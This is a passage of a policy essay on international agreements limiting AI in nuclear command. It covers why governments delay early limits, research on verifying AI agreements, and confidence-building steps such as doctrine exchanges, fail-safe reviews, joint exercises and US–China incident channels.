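Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control more likely. Rivals that once relied on informal understandings may want insurance and settle for an agreement with light monitoring. The United States and China have an informal understanding and know that a new American president will take office in January 2029. If Vaynman is right, officials may find it easier to win support for a modest written agreement around that time, though it would not place inspectors in command bunkers.

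### Why governments wait

Governments could try to agree on rules before anyone has built much of this software, but they rarely do. They mostly negotiate over weapons that at least one side already has. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised May 2026), Canfil attributes this to secrecy. The leading country hides its technology so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell how far behind the others are. By the time the leader discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

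In Canfil's model, early limits appeal only to a leader that is unusually far-sighted and has reason to expect its advantage to be brief. Canfil tests this on two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and on data about early restrictions since 1850. Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* deals with the same problem. Perry World House cites it when naming states' wish to stay flexible as one obstacle to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons.

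The Lima sentence is only an apparent exception. No government is known to have an AI system that decides on nuclear use, but Biden and Xi gave up a capability that neither wanted. As Canfil would lead one to expect, they promised nothing on warning and planning, where armed forces do want AI. American officials also do not talk as though they expect their lead to be short. AsiaOne reports that when Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in an interview, he also called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

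There is some reason to wait, because nobody yet knows which uses will be harmful, and a premature rule could ban software that makes false alarms less likely. But officers will build their routines around the software in the meantime, and a government can give up a plan more easily than a system its crews use every day.

### Tools for checking agreements on AI

A lot of recent research examines how countries could verify agreements about AI itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. It also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification,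 has been "notoriously violated", which suggests that a binding text would not be enough by itself.

Some proposals are very intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining tamper-proof cameras, resident inspectors, power and heat measurements, and mechanisms that could disable chips remotely. Engineers might also design chips that block prohibited work, though *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that such hardware may take several years to develop and deploy.

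Very little of this applies to nuclear command. The proposals are mainly meant to catch companies or governments that train huge models, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A program that filters radar returns or ranks strike options could probably run on a few computers in a bunker, where its power use would not stand out.

The proposed remedies are also poorly suited to nuclear command systems. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, operators must switch off hardware whenever inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing. No nuclear power would turn off its early-warning computers on those terms, or install chips that foreigners could disable. Scher and Thiergart offer physical access as a substitute for missing technology, but that is what countries are least willing to allow in a command centre.

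*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on the practice of international nuclear inspectors, who check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Both checks also apply to a promise of human control. A government might let foreigners confirm that an officer has to turn a key before a missile can launch, but it would be much harder to show that software has no other way to send the order.

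Kimball's proposal for "firebreaks" would help with this second problem. Warning software would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no software error could trigger a launch on its own. Inspectors can recognise a missing cable more easily than they can interpret a program. But they would still need access to one of the most secret rooms in the country, and they could not rule out a second cable elsewhere. A firebreak also does nothing about automation bias, since a person can still trust a false warning and pass it on to those with launch authority.

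Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that restrictions on AI would be hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk partly through self-imposed limits. Such limits protect a country from its own mistakes whether or not a rival believes in them. To reassure the rival as well, governments would have to share some information with it.

### What smaller steps would show

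Doctrine would be the easiest thing for governments to exchange. The reports that Russia, France and the United States submitted to the 2026 NPT conference already contain short passages on human control. Officials could compare such texts and ask about the differences. In 2022, for instance, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, and a Russian diplomat might ask whether that rules out a launch by a submarine captain who has lost contact with London. Doctrine can also indicate whether a country plans to launch on warning, and so roughly how long its leader would have to decide. But it contains only what a government is willing to publish. Lyndon Johnson publicly denied that advance launch authority existed, though he had approved it himself.

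A description of approval procedures would be more specific and so more useful. A government might state that two officers using different kinds of sensor must each confirm an attack before the warning reaches the leader, and that no order goes out unless a person acts. That would settle several of the unclear entries in the table. It would also give foreign intelligence agencies a claim to test, which a leaked manual could disprove. It would not prove that officers follow the procedure under pressure, or that software had not removed data that might have made them hesitate. Exact timings and locations would have to stay secret because they would help an attacker. Kimball suggests that governments report regularly to a standing group of experts from many countries, who could at least ask questions when an answer was vague.

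Fail-safe reviews, in which a country examines its own nuclear systems for faults and openings to cyberattack, avoid the trade-off between transparency and security because they don't require giving foreign inspectors access. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* presents a brief by Julia Berghofer on how France and Britain could conduct such reviews separately, together or with other nuclear powers. The network has also published a framework that governments can use to assess new technologies in their own command systems. Unlike foreign inspectors, a review team could feed false warnings to real crews and record how often they accept them, which would measure automation bias in the setting where it matters most. But rivals would learn only that a review had taken place, and perhaps how it was done. An automated launch system could also pass such a review, because the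 review checks for faults rather than for human control.

The United States and China do not appear to have held any publicly known joint exercise on AI in nuclear command. In the simplest kind, officials from both countries would sit in one room, with no military equipment, and play out a crisis in which software reports an attack that may not be real. Each side would learn what the other wants to check before acting, how long it thinks those checks take and what it means by approval. This may reveal more than a written definition. With rivals watching, the officials would have reason to look calmer than they might be in a real crisis. They would also have to use invented systems, so the exercise would show nothing about the real ones.

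The last step, a channel for reporting incidents, is the only one Washington and Beijing have agreed to. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes the kind of incident Jiang has in mind. One country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A caller who blamed the software might be lying, and the other side would have little time to decide. A channel that officials had already used for small incidents would therefore be more useful than one they were trying for the first time.

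Regular use would also produce some of the missing evidence about human control. A government that reports a malfunction admits that a machine acted without approval, and over several years such reports would give each side a rough idea of what the other has automated. For the same reason, governments may prefer not to report small incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in the new dialogue was due by November 2026. Neither government appears to have published any results from it.
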